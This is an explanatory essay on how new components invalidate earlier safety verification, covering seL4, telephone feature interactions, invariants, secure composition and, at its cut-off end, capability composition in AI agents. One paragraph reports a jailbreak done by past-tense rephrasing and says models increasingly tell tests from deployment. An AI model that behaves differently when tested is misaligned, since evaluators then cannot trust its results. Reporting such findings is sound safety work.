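# How new components break safety properties that were verified earlier

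## What does a verified safety property depend on?

Engineers check a system before relying on it, then keep adding to it. For example, a telephone network gains a service, an operating system gains a driver, or a language model goes through another round of training. Whether the earlier check is still valid after the addition depends on what it established and what the people who did it assumed.

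A component is any part of a system that contributes to its behaviour, whether somebody designed it or training formed it. The base system is the system as it was when it was checked. Verification means establishing that a system has a certain property, whether by proving the property, checking it in every state of a model, or testing it on samples. These three methods differ greatly in strength.

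A safety property is a statement that something bad never happens in any run of the system. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave a precise version, close to an earlier one by the computer scientist Leslie Lamport. They treat a run as an endless sequence of states, σ = s₀s₁s₂…, in which a program that has finished simply repeats its last state. A property P is a set of runs, and a program has the property if every run it can produce belongs to that set. P is a safety property if the following holds for every run σ:

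if σ ∉ P, then there is some i such that σᵢβ ∉ P for every continuation β

Here σᵢ stands for the first i states of σ. So a run that violates a safety property does so at an identifiable moment, and nothing later can undo the violation. For example, "Two processes never write to the same file at once" is a safety property. "Every request eventually gets an answer" is a liveness property rather than a safety property, because the answer may still come however long the wait has been.

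A safety property must hold in every run, so even one bad run in a billion makes it false. Developers of language models usually report something weaker, such as the share of harmful requests that a model refuses. A model with a refusal rate of 99 per cent can still have many bad runs, so we call this kind of measured rate "safety behaviour" rather than a safety property.

### Proof, exhaustive check and test

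A proof covers all runs, including ones nobody would think to try. The best-known example in software is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that keeps programs out of each other's memory. In *seL4*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues gave a machine-checked proof that its 8,700 lines of C code do what an abstract specification describes. Amazon has used proof more selectively. Brooker and Desai report in *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* that one team proved key properties of the boundary between Firecracker, the company's software for running virtual machines, and the untrusted customer system inside, so those properties hold whatever the customer's system does.

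Model checking is an automatic, exhaustive check. An engineer writes a finite model of the system, and a tool searches every state the model can reach for a violation. Newcombe, Rath and colleagues (2015) describe its use at Amazon on DynamoDB, a database that keeps copies of its data in several data centres. Rath, who had designed the copying scheme, had already tested the code at length with simulated network faults and had found several bugs by writing informal proofs. He then spent a couple of weeks writing a model of the design. The checker found three more bugs, some of which took as many as 35 steps to appear. One of them could lose data when a particular series of failures and recoveries overlapped with other work.

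Model checking verifies a model, which may differ from the real system. Katoen (2013) tells students in *Introduction to Model Checking* that the method is only as good as the model. Even a correct design can be implemented as incorrect code. To address this gap, Amazon's engineers built a tool in 2023 that, according to Brooker and Desai, compares the logs of running systems with the behaviour the model allows.

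Testing has the advantage of running the real system, but it covers only some inputs, so it can reveal errors but cannot show that there are none. Katoen gives the example of Intel's Pentium processor, which in 1994 turned out to give inaccurate results for about one in nine billion divisions of random numbers. A tester who tried a million random divisions would have had roughly a one in nine thousand chance of finding the fault. Replacing the processors cost about 500 million dollars.

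### What the evidence takes for granted

An inspector is checking that nobody can get from the street into a building's offices without a key. Ten of the eleven outside doors have sound locks. The eleventh, the loading bay shutter, stands open all day, but the inspector passes it because the bay is a closed room with no way through to the offices. The certificate is correct, but it depends on three premises. The first is the list of parts, which assumes that the building has no other outside doors. The second concerns the surroundings, for instance that nobody has leaned a ladder against an upstairs window. The third is the specification, the exact wording of what the inspector checked. It only requires that people enter with a key, so a burglar who uses a stolen one does not violate it.

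Software has the same three premises. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, expressed the dependence on the environment as E, S ⊢ R. R is what the customer wants to be true in the world, S is the specification of the machine, and E is a set of statements about the environment that hold whatever the machine does. R follows from E and S together, and S alone is not enough to establish it.

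His example is a lift. A sensor at each floor switches on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, the software then cuts the motor, and the car coasts another 8 inches. It stops a quarter of an inch short, which is fine. Suppose a refit adds a flywheel for a smoother ride, and the car then coasts 12 inches. It will stop 3.75 inches too high, and passengers will trip over the step. The software still meets its specification, but the coasting distance described in E has changed.

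For seL4 the premises are unusually easy to inspect, because the developers publish them.

*Which code is verified?*, a reply on the seL4 forum, explains that the proof at that time applied only to the C code for one combination of options, on one processor and with debugging switched off. The proof did not cover the boot code, which is about 1,200 lines according to the project's *What the Proofs Assume*.

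The surroundings matter most where devices have direct memory access (DMA), which lets them read and write memory without going through the processor. The proof of the seL4 kernel assumes that the computer has no such devices or that they behave correctly. seL4's developers explain that adding an ordinary driver cannot break the kernel's security, but adding a driver for a DMA device can, so that driver must also be verified "for the proof to carry over".

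A verified property depends on what its specification includes. seL4's proof that secrets do not leak covers only the channels in the model, which excludes timing, so a program could learn a secret by measuring how long something takes without contradicting the proof. The seL4 project warns more generally, in its overview of the proofs, that users may expect behaviour that the proved properties do not capture.

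Tests have these premises too, though people write them down less often. The version tested must be the version in use, the test inputs must resemble real ones, and the scoring must capture what matters. With language models, the premise about inputs fails easily. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites researchers who got past a model's safety training just by putting harmful requests into the past tense. It also reports that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real deployment. An evaluator can no longer assume that a model behaves in use as it did in the test.

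### Three outcomes of an addition

The office building now gets a twelfth door. If the old evidence doesn't cover the new door, there are three possibilities, and they need different remedies.

The new part may itself violate the property. For example, builders might add a door from the street into the offices without fitting a lock. A computer equivalent is a DMA device that overwrites the kernel's memory. Someone can find this kind of fault by examining only the new part.

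Old and new parts may violate the property only in combination. This time the builders put an unlocked door between the loading bay and the office corridor. The door is harmless by itself, like many unlocked indoor doors, because it does not lead to the street. The shutter was also harmless while the bay led nowhere. Now anyone can walk in through the shutter and the new door. An inspector would miss this by checking only the new door, or by only confirming that nothing on the old certificate had changed.

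The same thing happens in an exercise by Katoen. Three programs share a number x and repeat forever. Inc adds 1 if x is below 200, Dec subtracts 1 if x is above 0, and Reset sets x to 0 if it equals 200. If x starts between 0 and 200, and each program tests x in one step and changes it in the next, does x always stay in that range?

Inc and Dec together keep x between 0 and 200. After Dec's test succeeds, Inc can only raise x before Dec subtracts. Likewise, Dec can only lower x between Inc's test and its addition. A model checker could confirm this by visiting at most 804 states (201 values of x and two positions for each program). Reset is also safe on its own, since it only ever sets x to 0. But when all three run together, x can become −1. Suppose x is 200 and Dec's test succeeds. Before Dec subtracts, Reset's test also succeeds and Reset sets x to 0. Dec then subtracts 1, which leaves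 x at −1.

Rhode Island's building code guards against both outcomes. It requires an addition to meet the standards for new construction, which deals with a bad door. It also requires the old building and the addition together to conform no less than the old building did before, which would catch the loading bay. An addition is non-monotonic if it makes something false that was true of the base system, whether by its own fault or in combination with older parts.

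The remaining possibility is that the property still holds but the old evidence no longer shows it. Suppose builders add a twelfth door, with an excellent lock, to a building whose certificate covers eleven. Nobody can get in without a key, as before, but the certificate doesn't cover the new door. Similarly, if the seL4 kernel is compiled with an option outside the verified configuration, it may be safe, but the proof does not apply to it. Someone has to extend the evidence to cover the addition or show that the addition could not have affected the property.

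In practice the last two outcomes are hard to tell apart. Someone who has the old certificate and knows only that a well-made door has been added somewhere cannot tell whether the building is still secure. They have to inspect the whole building again, or at least everything the new door touches. An easy way to repeat the check is therefore very useful. Newcombe and colleagues say one of the main benefits of their models is that engineers can use the checker to find out whether a change to a running service is safe before they make it.

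### Components that nobody built

People designed and installed every component discussed so far. In telephony and software, the usual unit is the feature, which *Feature interaction* (Calder, Kolberg and colleagues, 2003) defines as a component of additional functionality on top of the core software. Call forwarding and call screening are examples. Developers mostly build and test each feature in isolation. This causes problems, but it is possible only because a feature has a name and a boundary, and can usually be turned off.

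The components of a neural network usually have no assigned names or boundaries, and it may not be possible to remove one. A network consists of simple units in layers, and its weights are the numbers that set how strongly one unit affects another. Activations are the values that the units take while the network processes a particular input. Training adjusts the weights over a huge number of examples until the outputs improve by some measure. Fine-tuning is further training after the main training, to suit the network to a task or make it more useful. The components that a network acquires during training include learned features, which are directions or patterns in the activations that represent something, and circuits, which are sets of connected parts that together carry out a computation.

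Geometry can also make a learned feature hard to remove. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found that very small networks trained on artificial data can store more features than they have dimensions, provided that few are active at once. In one case, five features shared a two-dimensional space. Five directions in a plane cannot all be at right angles to each other, so they overlap, and erasing one damages the rest. If they are evenly spaced, deleting everything that lies along one direction cuts two of the other four to about 59 per cent of their length. Elhage and colleagues say it is unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. If it does, knowing exactly where a feature lies is not enough to remove it without damaging others.

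Large models are also hard to verify because, according to Bengio and colleagues, information is spread so widely over their neurons that it is hard to isolate the parts responsible for a given behaviour. They conclude that nobody can yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that a model will avoid a specific harmful behaviour. Evidence about such models is therefore mostly of the weakest kind, tests on samples. The first premise of the building inspection was a list of the parts, and nobody can yet list all of a large model's learned features. Developers still fine-tune models after release. They can rerun the old tests and compare the scores, but they generally cannot start by examining the new part directly, as the building inspector does.

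## What did telephone engineers find when new features broke old ones?

Telephone engineers have documented many cases in which features such as call waiting work well alone but badly together. Companies could add features easily once computers began to control telephone switches in the 1960s, according to Zave's *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction* (1999). When features that each work as intended alone behave differently in combination, engineers call this a feature interaction.

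At first, experienced designers dealt with interactions by hand. According to Reiff-Marganiec (2002), in *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions in Evolving Telecommunications Systems*, this worked because there were few features and the company that built the switch usually built the features too. By the end of the 1980s, the work had become laborious. *Service Interaction Strategies for the Intelligent Network* (1989), a Bell Labs paper, describes engineers going through the existing features one by one to decide how a new one should behave with each. Its example is automatic callback, which lets a caller who finds a line busy ask the network to connect the call once the line is free. Call waiting lets a subscriber take a second call during the first, so the second caller hears ringing instead of a busy tone and cannot use callback unless the subscriber already has another call waiting.

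Accounts differ on when the industry first saw this as a general problem. Zave's *About Feature Interaction* dates it to the early 1980s, while Reiff-Marganiec dates it to the end of the 1980s. The first workshop on the subject took place in Florida in December 1992, according to the FORCES Project's *Telecommunications Service Bibliography*, and by 2000 there had been six.

### Why telephone networks were prone to it

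Every telephone feature modifies the same basic service, a live conversation between people, so features interact more often than the parts of most programs do. Even 1,000 features make 499,500 pairs, and Braithwaite and Atlee (1994), in *Towards Automated Detection of Feature Interactions*, refer to thousands of features, too many for people to compare in every combination.

Developers who tested features in isolation, often years apart, could easily miss conflicts between them. The patent *Method and system for feature interaction detection in a telecommunication network* points out that running one feature can violate another's assumptions about its environment. In Jackson's terms, a feature's environment E includes the other features, so E changes whenever someone adds a new one.

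The telephone made matters worse because it has so few signals. *Making a Simple Interface Complex* (Griffeth, 1996) describes the "flash", a brief press of the switch-hook. Depending on the context, it can mean "give me a dial tone for a new call", "add this person to the conversation", "switch to the call on hold" or "drop the last person I added". In Griffeth's own household, people who had finished with their voice mail sometimes pressed the switch-hook too briefly. The switch treated this as a flash and put the voice mail on hold. When they hung up after their next call, the telephone rang, and whoever answered heard the voice-mail menu.

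As the market opened to competition, the telephone industry was planning the "intelligent network", a set of capabilities from which companies could build new services. Cameron, Griffeth and colleagues (1993), in *A feature-interaction benchmark for IN and beyond*, say it was meant to introduce features faster in a competitive market with many suppliers, and they call feature interaction a major roadblock. A designer could no longer read all the code. Reiff-Marganiec notes that competitors kept their source code secret, and that the switch software was old, fragile and badly documented, so even a company's own engineers could not rely on its documentation.

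### Two cases, event by event

In the first case, a subscriber, B, has both call waiting and call forwarding on busy. With call waiting alone, whenever a call arrives while B is talking to someone, B hears a tone and can take the new call. With forwarding alone, the network sends any such call straight to another number that B has chosen.

We can use Braithwaite and Atlee's model of a switch to trace what happens when B has both features. In the model, a basic program handles B's end of each call, and B's active features sit above it in a stack, in order of priority.

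1. B is talking to a friend when A calls. The basic program looks for a free line and finds that B is busy.
2. It prepares to move to a state in which A would hear the busy tone. Before it moves, it sends a notice of the change through the stack, starting at the top.
3. If call waiting is at the top, it consumes the notice and stops the change. B hears the tone and A hears ringing.
4. Forwarding, lower in the stack, was waiting for the same notice and never receives it. The call stays with B.

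If call waiting has the higher priority, forwarding's property fails. If forwarding has the higher priority, the call goes to the other number, B hears nothing, and call waiting's property fails. The code of both features is correct, so somebody has to choose which takes priority, and the choice can vary. The office-telephone manual page *Call Waiting/Internal Call Waiting* covers a telephone that is busy and has another call waiting. The system forwards calls to the attendant if the telephone is an analogue model, but not if it is one of the manufacturer's own models with a call-waiting key.

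The second case involves three people, and no single subscriber has both features. A has originating call screening, which blocks A's calls to numbers on a list, and C is on the list. B forwards all calls to C. When each feature runs alone, screening ensures that A never gets through to C, and forwarding ensures that calls to B go to C. Au and Atlee (1997) trace what happens when A calls B in *Evaluation of a State-Based Model of Feature Interactions*.

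1. A dials B's number. Screening compares it with the list, does not find it there, and lets the call proceed.
2. The call reaches B's end of the network. Forwarding suspends it there and starts a second call, from B's end to C.
3. C answers. Forwarding now passes signals between the two calls, and A and C can talk.

This time screening's property fails and forwarding's holds. "A is never connected to C" is a safety property in the strict sense, and the run violates it at the moment C answers. Screening checked B's number, as it should have. It never checked C's, because A didn't dial it. Au and Atlee write the assumption behind the feature roughly as

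x ∈ lconn(A) ⇒ OCS(x)

where lconn(A) is the set of people A is in effect talking to, whatever the physical route, and OCS(x) means that screening has checked x's number. After step 3, C is in lconn(A) but OCS(C) is false.

The network could refuse to forward the call, but then B's forwarding would fail instead. A subscriber can produce the same result alone by forwarding their own telephone to a forbidden number and then dialling their own number.

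### Interaction as a broken property

Researchers did not always mean the same thing by "interaction". *Formal criteria for feature interactions in telecommunications systems* calls the usage rather fuzzy. Much of the formal work adopted the definition set out in a review by Calder and colleagues. Let F₁ and F₂ be two features, each running on the basic service, and let φ₁ and φ₂ be the properties they should have. The symbol ⊨ means "satisfies", and ⊕ means combining features.

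F₁ ⊨ φ₁ and F₂ ⊨ φ₂, but not F₁ ⊕ F₂ ⊨ φ₁ ∧ φ₂

If all of this is true, the features interact. Both telephone cases meet this definition, which is useful because a computer can check it, at least for small models.

However, the definition covers only conflicts with properties that somebody wrote down. Suppose the designer of screening had written φ₁ as "no call goes through if the caller dials a number on the list". In the second case A dialled B, so φ₁ and φ₂ both hold and there is no interaction under the definition, even though A still talks to C. A designer could easily make this mistake, because the weaker wording describes exactly what the code does.

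One of Zave's examples, from email, goes wrong in the same way. Bob corresponds with Alice under an anonymous address, and a remailer forwards her messages to his real one. Bob then goes on holiday and turns on an automatic reply. When Alice next writes, the remailer forwards her message and the automatic reply goes back to her from Bob's real address, revealing who he is. If the written properties are "mail to the anonymous address reaches Bob" and "everyone who writes to Bob gets a reply", the combination satisfies both. To catch the leak, someone would have had to add the property that Alice never learns Bob's real address.

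Some researchers searched for generic signs of trouble instead of checking written properties. These signs included deadlock, in which everything waits for something else, and states from which the system could go two ways. Calder and colleagues think this approach may be better suited to interactions that nobody predicted. It would not help much with the screened call, because that call goes through normally.

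It is also hard to write down everything that matters. Zave says that telephony has very few general principles for checking a combination of features. For example, suppose Alice forwards her calls to Bob and Bob forwards his to Carol. Whether a call to Alice should reach Carol depends on why they chose those settings. It should if Alice is on holiday and Bob is her secretary, working at Carol's desk today. It should not if Bob is on holiday, Alice is borrowing his office and Carol is his secretary, because Alice's calls would go to Bob's secretary instead of to Alice.

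The definition also includes interactions that people want. If a company deliberately gives call waiting priority over call forwarding, it violates the forwarding property as written. Zave complains that most of the literature treats every interaction as bad.

### Sorting the cases

Cameron and colleagues collected examples so that researchers could test how much of the problem a proposed method covered. They grouped the examples by cause because they reasoned that problems with the same cause may have the same solution. Au and Atlee, who worked through the 1994 version of this benchmark, give three broad causes: features violate each other's assumptions, the network provides too little support, or the difficulty is common to all distributed systems.

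The screened call is an example of the first cause, and the ambiguous flash is an example of the second. The third can occur when one person uses automatic callback and the other uses automatic recall, which rings the last person who called. A tries to reach B, finds the line busy and turns on callback. When B hangs up, the network starts to connect A to B, and at the same moment B uses recall to ring A. Both calls fail because both lines are busy. If both users keep trying, this can repeat indefinitely.

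The benchmark also sorts its examples by the users and network components involved. It has 22 numbered examples, but Au and Atlee count 23 interactions because the second example contains two.

| Who and what is involved | Examples | One of them |
|---|---|---|
| One user, one network component | 1–5 | Call waiting and three-way calling each need a "bridge" to handle a second call, and the line has only one |
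| One user, several components | 6–8 | A traveller presses # to give voice mail a command, and credit-card calling takes it as a request for a new call |
| Several users, one component | 9–10 | A subscriber forwards their own telephone to a number they have screened, then dials themselves |
| Several users, several components | 11–18 | A's screening passes a call that B's forwarding sends to C |
| A customer's feature and a system feature | 19–22 | Long-distance calling affects a message-rate charge |

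The largest group, with eight examples, involves several users and several components. Checking what each customer has bought can miss these interactions. In the screening case, for example, neither A nor B has a suspicious combination of features.

Au and Atlee's tool detected 11 of the 23 interactions, and they expected it to detect four more. One of those four was the screened call, which the tool missed because it could not yet check written assumptions. It missed the callback race because their model left out how long things take. The remaining seven interactions involved services or features that their notation could not describe.

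Keck and Kuehn (1998), in *The feature and service interaction problem in telecommunications systems*, surveyed work from 1988 to 1998. They sorted interactions by where they arise, for instance in conflicting requirements or in competition for a resource, and argued that these sources were too varied for any single approach to handle them all. Cameron and Velthuijsen (1993), in *Feature interactions in telecommunications systems*, had already found that every existing approach was a partial solution. Keck and Kuehn also classified the approaches by general kind (detecting, resolving or preventing interactions), method, the stage in a feature's life at which they apply, and type of network.

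Zave lists eight common causes of new features breaking old ones, including callers with conflicting goals and protocols designed for two parties but now used for more. Zave judges that moving to internet telephony relieves only one of these causes, overloaded signals.

### How common and how costly were they?

Griffeth worked at Bellcore, the research company that the regional American telephone companies owned jointly. She counted the interactions between eight common features, including call waiting, three-way calling and the emergency number 911. Of the 28 possible pairs, 20 (71 per cent) had interactions that engineers had already identified and specified. Some pairs had more than one, bringing the total to 37.

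That rate is high, but it is not a failure rate. A specified interaction is one whose correct outcome has already been decided, and many of the 37 may never have troubled a customer. The sample is also small and consists of popular features, which had probably received more attention than most. Griffeth counted only pairs, but eight features also make 56 groups of three. Calder (1998) observed in *What use are formal design and analysis methods to telecommunications services?* that most formal analyses could not go beyond pairs either.

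There is little evidence of how much feature interactions cost. Zave calls them a notorious source of bugs, delays and overspending. *Feature interaction analysis in the Advanced Intelligent Network* (McConnell, Nilson and Silverstein, 1993), written from the telephone companies' side, calls analysing them a major obstacle to introducing services quickly. These writers knew the business well, and their agreement is some evidence that the problem was serious, but neither source gives a figure, so a reader cannot tell whether interactions consumed one per cent of a development budget or thirty.

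Calder and colleagues found the industry reluctant, for competitive reasons, to discuss how it dealt with feature interactions, and could only assume that it had taken up some of the research. Telephone companies had made little use of software that catches interactions during a call, and the reviewers speculate that designers may have been able to handle the problems they met by practical means beforehand. They add that a single call costs very little, so when two features conflict, the network can cut the call off and at worst annoy a few people. If they are right, interactions may have been common and expensive to design around, yet seldom serious once a feature was in use. Other kinds of system cannot always abandon an operation with so little harm.

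### What a new feature does to an old proof

Suppose an engineer describes the basic telephone service as a set of logical statements, T, and proves some result φ from them. In ordinary logic, extra premises never take a conclusion away:

if T ⊢ φ, then T ∪ {ψ} ⊢ φ for any new statement ψ

This is called monotonicity. It seems to mean that engineers can add a feature by adding statements about it, and keep all their old proofs.

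Let T contain the statement "a caller who reaches a busy line hears the busy tone", and let ψ describe call waiting: "a caller who reaches a busy line with call waiting hears ringing and no busy tone". When somebody calls such a line, the two statements together imply that the caller both hears the busy tone and does not. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a contradiction. The old proof of φ is still valid, but we can now also prove that φ is false, so neither proof establishes whether φ holds.

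The engineer can avoid the contradiction by changing the old statement to "a caller who reaches a busy line without call waiting hears the busy tone". The description is then consistent, but it changes T instead of only adding to it, so the engineer must recheck every proof that relied on the original wording.

Calder and colleagues credit Hugo Velthuijsen, who co-wrote the benchmark, with first explaining this difficulty. They say it is the usual case because a new feature nearly always requires a change to the original service. In slightly broader terms, Calder had written in 1998 that new features are usually "non-conservative" extensions. A conservative extension may introduce new vocabulary, but it doesn't let you prove anything new about what the old vocabulary could already describe. Call waiting is non-conservative because it changes what a caller to a busy line hears.

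The screened call shows how a valid proof can stop applying when a new feature makes one of its premises false. In the basic service, the telephone that answers is always the one whose number the caller dialled. Screening stops A from dialling C, so A never reaches C. Once B forwards calls, the telephone that answers may not be the one A dialled, and the proof no longer applies. A's screening and telephone have not changed, so A has no reason to suspect this.

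Velthuijsen proposed using non-monotonic logics, in which a rule holds by default and new information can invalidate a conclusion. The rule "a busy line gives the busy tone" would then hold until someone added an exception. Most researchers preferred to keep ordinary logic and work around the problem. Calder and colleagues single out a proposal by Hall, who separates a feature's foreground (the behaviour it is meant to provide) from its background (the ordinary service around it). Many apparent conflicts are between one feature's foreground and another's background, and an engineer can set these aside as spurious.

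Zave describes a way to add features without editing the old ones. Call waiting and forwarding on busy are both "busy treatments", and suppose each has a condition under which it applies and a priority. If B₁ applies under condition E₁, and B₂ is a new treatment with higher priority and condition E₂, then B₁ should now act only when

E₁ ∧ ¬E₂

An engineer could rewrite B₁ to say that it doesn't act when E₂ is true, and rewrite it again for every later treatment that outranks it. Alternatively, the system can have a general rule that only the highest-priority treatment whose condition is met may act. B₁'s description then stays the same, and Zave regards the resulting interaction as entirely intentional and desirable. But according to that description, B₁ acts whenever E₁ is true, and it no longer does when E₂ is also true. An engineer who proves something from the description alone can therefore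 be wrong about the running system.

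## When does a proof survive the addition of a component?

Telephone engineers often could not tell from a feature's description alone whether an old proof about that feature still held. The difficulty is easier to see in a program with a single variable.

A counter x starts at 0, and its only action, Add, adds 2. The property is that x is never 3. This is a safety property in Alpern and Schneider's sense, because once x reaches 3, nothing later in the run can undo the violation. The counter takes the values 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, so the property holds.

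An engineer now adds another action, Nudge, which changes x to 1 whenever x is 0. If Nudge were the only action, x would go from 0 to 1 and stay there, so Nudge alone never reaches 3 either. With both actions, the counter can go

0, 1, 3

Nudge moves x to 1, which the property allows, and then Add moves it to 3. The violation happens in Add, which has not changed, so testing whether Nudge ever sets x to 3 will not reveal the problem.

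### Proving more than the property

Suppose someone tries to prove the original property by assuming that x is not 3 before Add runs and showing that it is not 3 afterwards. The attempt fails because the assumption allows x to be 1 beforehand, even though this never happens in the base system. The proof needs a stronger statement, such as "x is even".

An inductive invariant is a statement that is true at the start and that every action preserves, whatever state the action starts from, as long as the statement was true in that state. Logicians write the condition as {I} s {I}, where I is the statement and s is the action. For the counter:

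{x is even} x := x + 2 {x is even}

Since 3 is odd, x is never 3. Nudge fails the same check because it changes x from 0, which is even, to 1, which is odd. The engineer can find the problem by looking at Nudge alone.

Katz's *Aspect Categories and Classes of Temporal Properties* gives the general rule. If I is an inductive invariant of the base system and every step t of the new code satisfies {I} t {I}, then I also holds in the combined system. Nobody has to recheck the old code or work out when the new code will run. In one of Katz's examples, the invariant is x > y > 0, and the new code doubles both numbers under some complicated condition. Doubling preserves the invariant, so the engineer can ignore the condition.

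This method also catches the bug in Katoen's exercise, where Inc and Dec keep x between 0 and 200 until Reset is added. Checking Reset against that range alone would miss the bug, because Reset only sets x to 0. But the range is not inductive, because it allows x to be 0 when Dec is about to subtract. An inductive version also requires x to be below 200 whenever Inc is about to add, and above 0 whenever Dec is about to subtract. Inc and Dec preserve this stronger invariant, but Reset can break it by setting x to 0 when Dec is about to subtract.

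A new action can fail the check and still be harmless. Suppose it changes 4 to 5 instead of 0 to 1. Then x can become 5, 7, 9 and so on, but never 3, so the property still holds even though the proof from evenness no longer works. If the proof had used the weaker invariant "x is even or greater than 3", the new action would have passed the check. Add also preserves this invariant, which still excludes 3.

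No weaker invariant would work, because from any other whole number Add eventually reaches 3. So if a new action takes the running counter outside this invariant, the property itself is false. An engineer who expects additions should therefore record the weakest invariant they can prove, though it may be hard to find in a large program.

### Writing down what each component assumes

The engineer who checked Nudge had to know the invariant behind the old proof. In assume-guarantee reasoning, each component instead comes with a statement of what it assumes about everything around it and what it guarantees as long as that assumption holds. Jayadev Misra and K. Mani Chandy worked out a version for processes that exchange messages, Cliff Jones one for programs that share variables, and Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport later developed a more general theory.

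In Jones's version, a component's rely condition R describes the changes that others may make to the shared variables, and its guarantee G describes the changes it makes itself. Two components fit together if

G₁ ⇒ R₂ and G₂ ⇒ R₁

For Add, R could be "others change x only by even amounts" and G could be "Add changes x only by 2". Nudge changes x by 1, so its guarantee does not imply Add's rely condition. The engineer can see this by comparing two short statements, without reading any code. This would have suited the telephone companies because they kept their source code secret from each other.

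An engineer has to check whether a new component disturbs the old ones and also, though this is easy to forget, whether the new component relies on something the old ones never guaranteed.

Two components can each rely on the other's guarantee if the guarantees are safety properties, even though the reasoning can look circular. Suppose x and y both start at 0, one program repeatedly adds y to x, and another repeatedly adds x to y. Each program guarantees that the number it changes stays even, provided the other number is even. Both numbers therefore stay even, because the first step to make either one odd would have to do so by adding two even numbers, which is impossible. Abadi and Lamport's theory makes this precise by requiring each component to keep its guarantee for at least one step longer than its surroundings satisfy its assumption.

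The same argument fails for liveness properties. Suppose two people each promise to eventually send a form if the other eventually sends one. Both can wait forever without breaking their promises, so there is no first moment at which either has done something wrong.

Assume-guarantee reasoning helps only with assumptions that are written down, and the designer of call screening had little reason to state that the telephone that answers is the one the caller dialled.

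### Code that observes, restricts or alters

Some kinds of added code let an engineer keep an old proof without knowing its invariant. Katz studies "aspects", modules that a tool inserts at chosen points in an existing program. Katz's example program gives students exams on adding fractions.

| What the new code does | Katz's example | What still holds |
|---|---|---|
| Observes ("spectative") | Counts right and wrong answers | All safety and liveness properties, and statements that some run can do a certain thing |
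| Restricts ("regulative") | Refuses to start an exam for anyone under 7 | All safety properties |
| Alters values, but always leaves the old code in a state it could already have been in ("weakly invasive") | Reduces fractions to their lowest terms | Any invariant that the new code itself preserves |
| Alters values freely ("strongly invasive") | Reduces fractions, but may produce negative ones that the old program never had | Any inductive invariant that the new code itself preserves |

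The scoring code changes only its own counters. If we ignore those counters, the program has the same runs as before, except that it pauses in some states while the scoring code executes. No property of the old variables can change, as long as the scoring code always finishes.

Code that restricts a program removes some of its runs or cuts them short, so a safety property that held throughout every old run also holds in what remains. But liveness properties can fail. For example, a component that halts the program when a number grows too large may stop it before a student gets a mark. Liveness properties survive if the new code only refuses requests from outside, as the age check does, because nobody could guarantee that those requests would arrive.

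The counter shows the difference between the two kinds of altering code. Resetting x from 6 to 0 returns it to a value the old proof already covers, so "x is never 3" still holds, and showing this does not require knowing that x is always even. Nudge leaves x at 1, a value the base system never reaches, so the old proof does not cover what Add does next.

A new action can break a safety property that depends on history even if it produces only values that were already reachable. With Add alone, x reaches 10 only after it has been 8. An action that changes x from 0 to 10 makes that false, even though x could already reach 10.

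Some properties are not guaranteed to survive in any of these classes. Added code takes time, so a guarantee that a reply arrives within five milliseconds can fail even if the new code only observes. Statements about what happens in the very next step can fail too. Katz also points out that observing code can copy a private value into a new public variable, which exposes the value without changing any old variable.

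*Aspects Preserving Properties* (Djoko Djoko, Douence and Fradet, 2009) develops related classes, including observers and "aborters". It also proposes languages in which a programmer can write only code of a given class, so nobody has to classify the code afterwards.

### Secure parts that leak together

Secrecy behaves differently because checking it requires comparing runs. Whether an observer learns a secret depends on what they would have seen if the secret had been different, and a single run cannot show that. *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1986) shows how to split a property of individual runs into a safety part and a liveness part, so its result does not cover secrecy.

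Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined noninterference for systems whose outputs depend only on their inputs. Such a system has this property if deleting all the secret inputs leaves the public outputs unchanged. For other systems, researchers used a looser condition. Whatever an observer sees must be compatible with every possible sequence of secret inputs.

*Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (Daryl McCullough, 1988) addresses what happens when systems with security properties are joined. *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996), a report that McCullough co-wrote, describes two systems that are secure separately but leak information when connected.

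System A receives secret messages and can send them at any time. At some point it sends a public "stop" signal, then publicly reports whether the total number of secret messages it sent and received before the signal was odd or even. System B works the same way, except that it receives the stop signal instead of sending it.

A's report alone reveals nothing about A's secret inputs. An observer who sees "odd" cannot tell whether A received a secret message or sent one. The same is true of B's report.

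Now someone connects the two, so that each sends its secret messages to the other and A sends its stop signal to B.

1. Suppose A and B exchange five secret messages before the signal. Both count five, and both report "odd".
2. Suppose they exchange five, and someone outside also sends A a secret message. A counts six and reports "even", while B still reports "odd".
3. An observer who sees the reports differ knows that a secret message came in from outside.

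The reports differ exactly when the number of secret messages from outside is odd. Before the systems were connected, each one's unpredictable messages hid its inputs. Now the same messages enter both counts, so comparing the reports cancels them out.

McCullough proposed a stricter property called restrictiveness. Roughly, a system must respond to a public input in the same way whether or not a secret input came just before it. B fails this test because a secret message followed immediately by "stop" can produce a different report from "stop" alone. McCullough's *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (1990) shows that connecting restrictive systems produces another restrictive system. Brackin and colleagues note that restrictiveness and noninterference are the same for the predictable machines in Goguen and Meseguer's work. The leak therefore occurs only if the systems are unpredictable,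 which is usually true of systems that run several processes at once.

Stricter properties exclude some harmless systems. UC Davis' *Lecture 13, April 27* (2026), from a computer security course, discusses another property that survives composition, which forbids a system from producing secret output unless a secret input caused it. This rules out a system that copies public inputs to a secret output, although that system leaks nothing. To avoid placing overly strict requirements on every part, Shi, McDermid and Moffett (1993) used rely and guarantee conditions that account for how the parts are connected.

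Several practical program checkers, including Jif, FlowCaml and SPARK Examiner, enforce a form of noninterference. In *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems*, Rafnsson and Sabelfeld found that two programs that satisfy this form can make an insecure system when they run side by side.

### Harmless capabilities that enable a forbidden one

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) applies the question to AI agents, which use tools such as search engines and booking services to carry out tasks. The paper represents what agents can do as a set of capabilities, with rules about which capabilities jointly enable others. The closure of a set A, written cl(A), consists of A and every capability that the rules eventually produce from it. A set is safe if its closure contains no forbidden capability.

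The main theorem needs only three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, where f is forbidden. The only rule is that u₁ and u₂ together enable f. For example, u₁ could be reading customers' records, u₂ sending messages to strangers, and f leaking the records.

cl({u₁}) = {u₁}

cl({u₂}) = {u₂}

cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}

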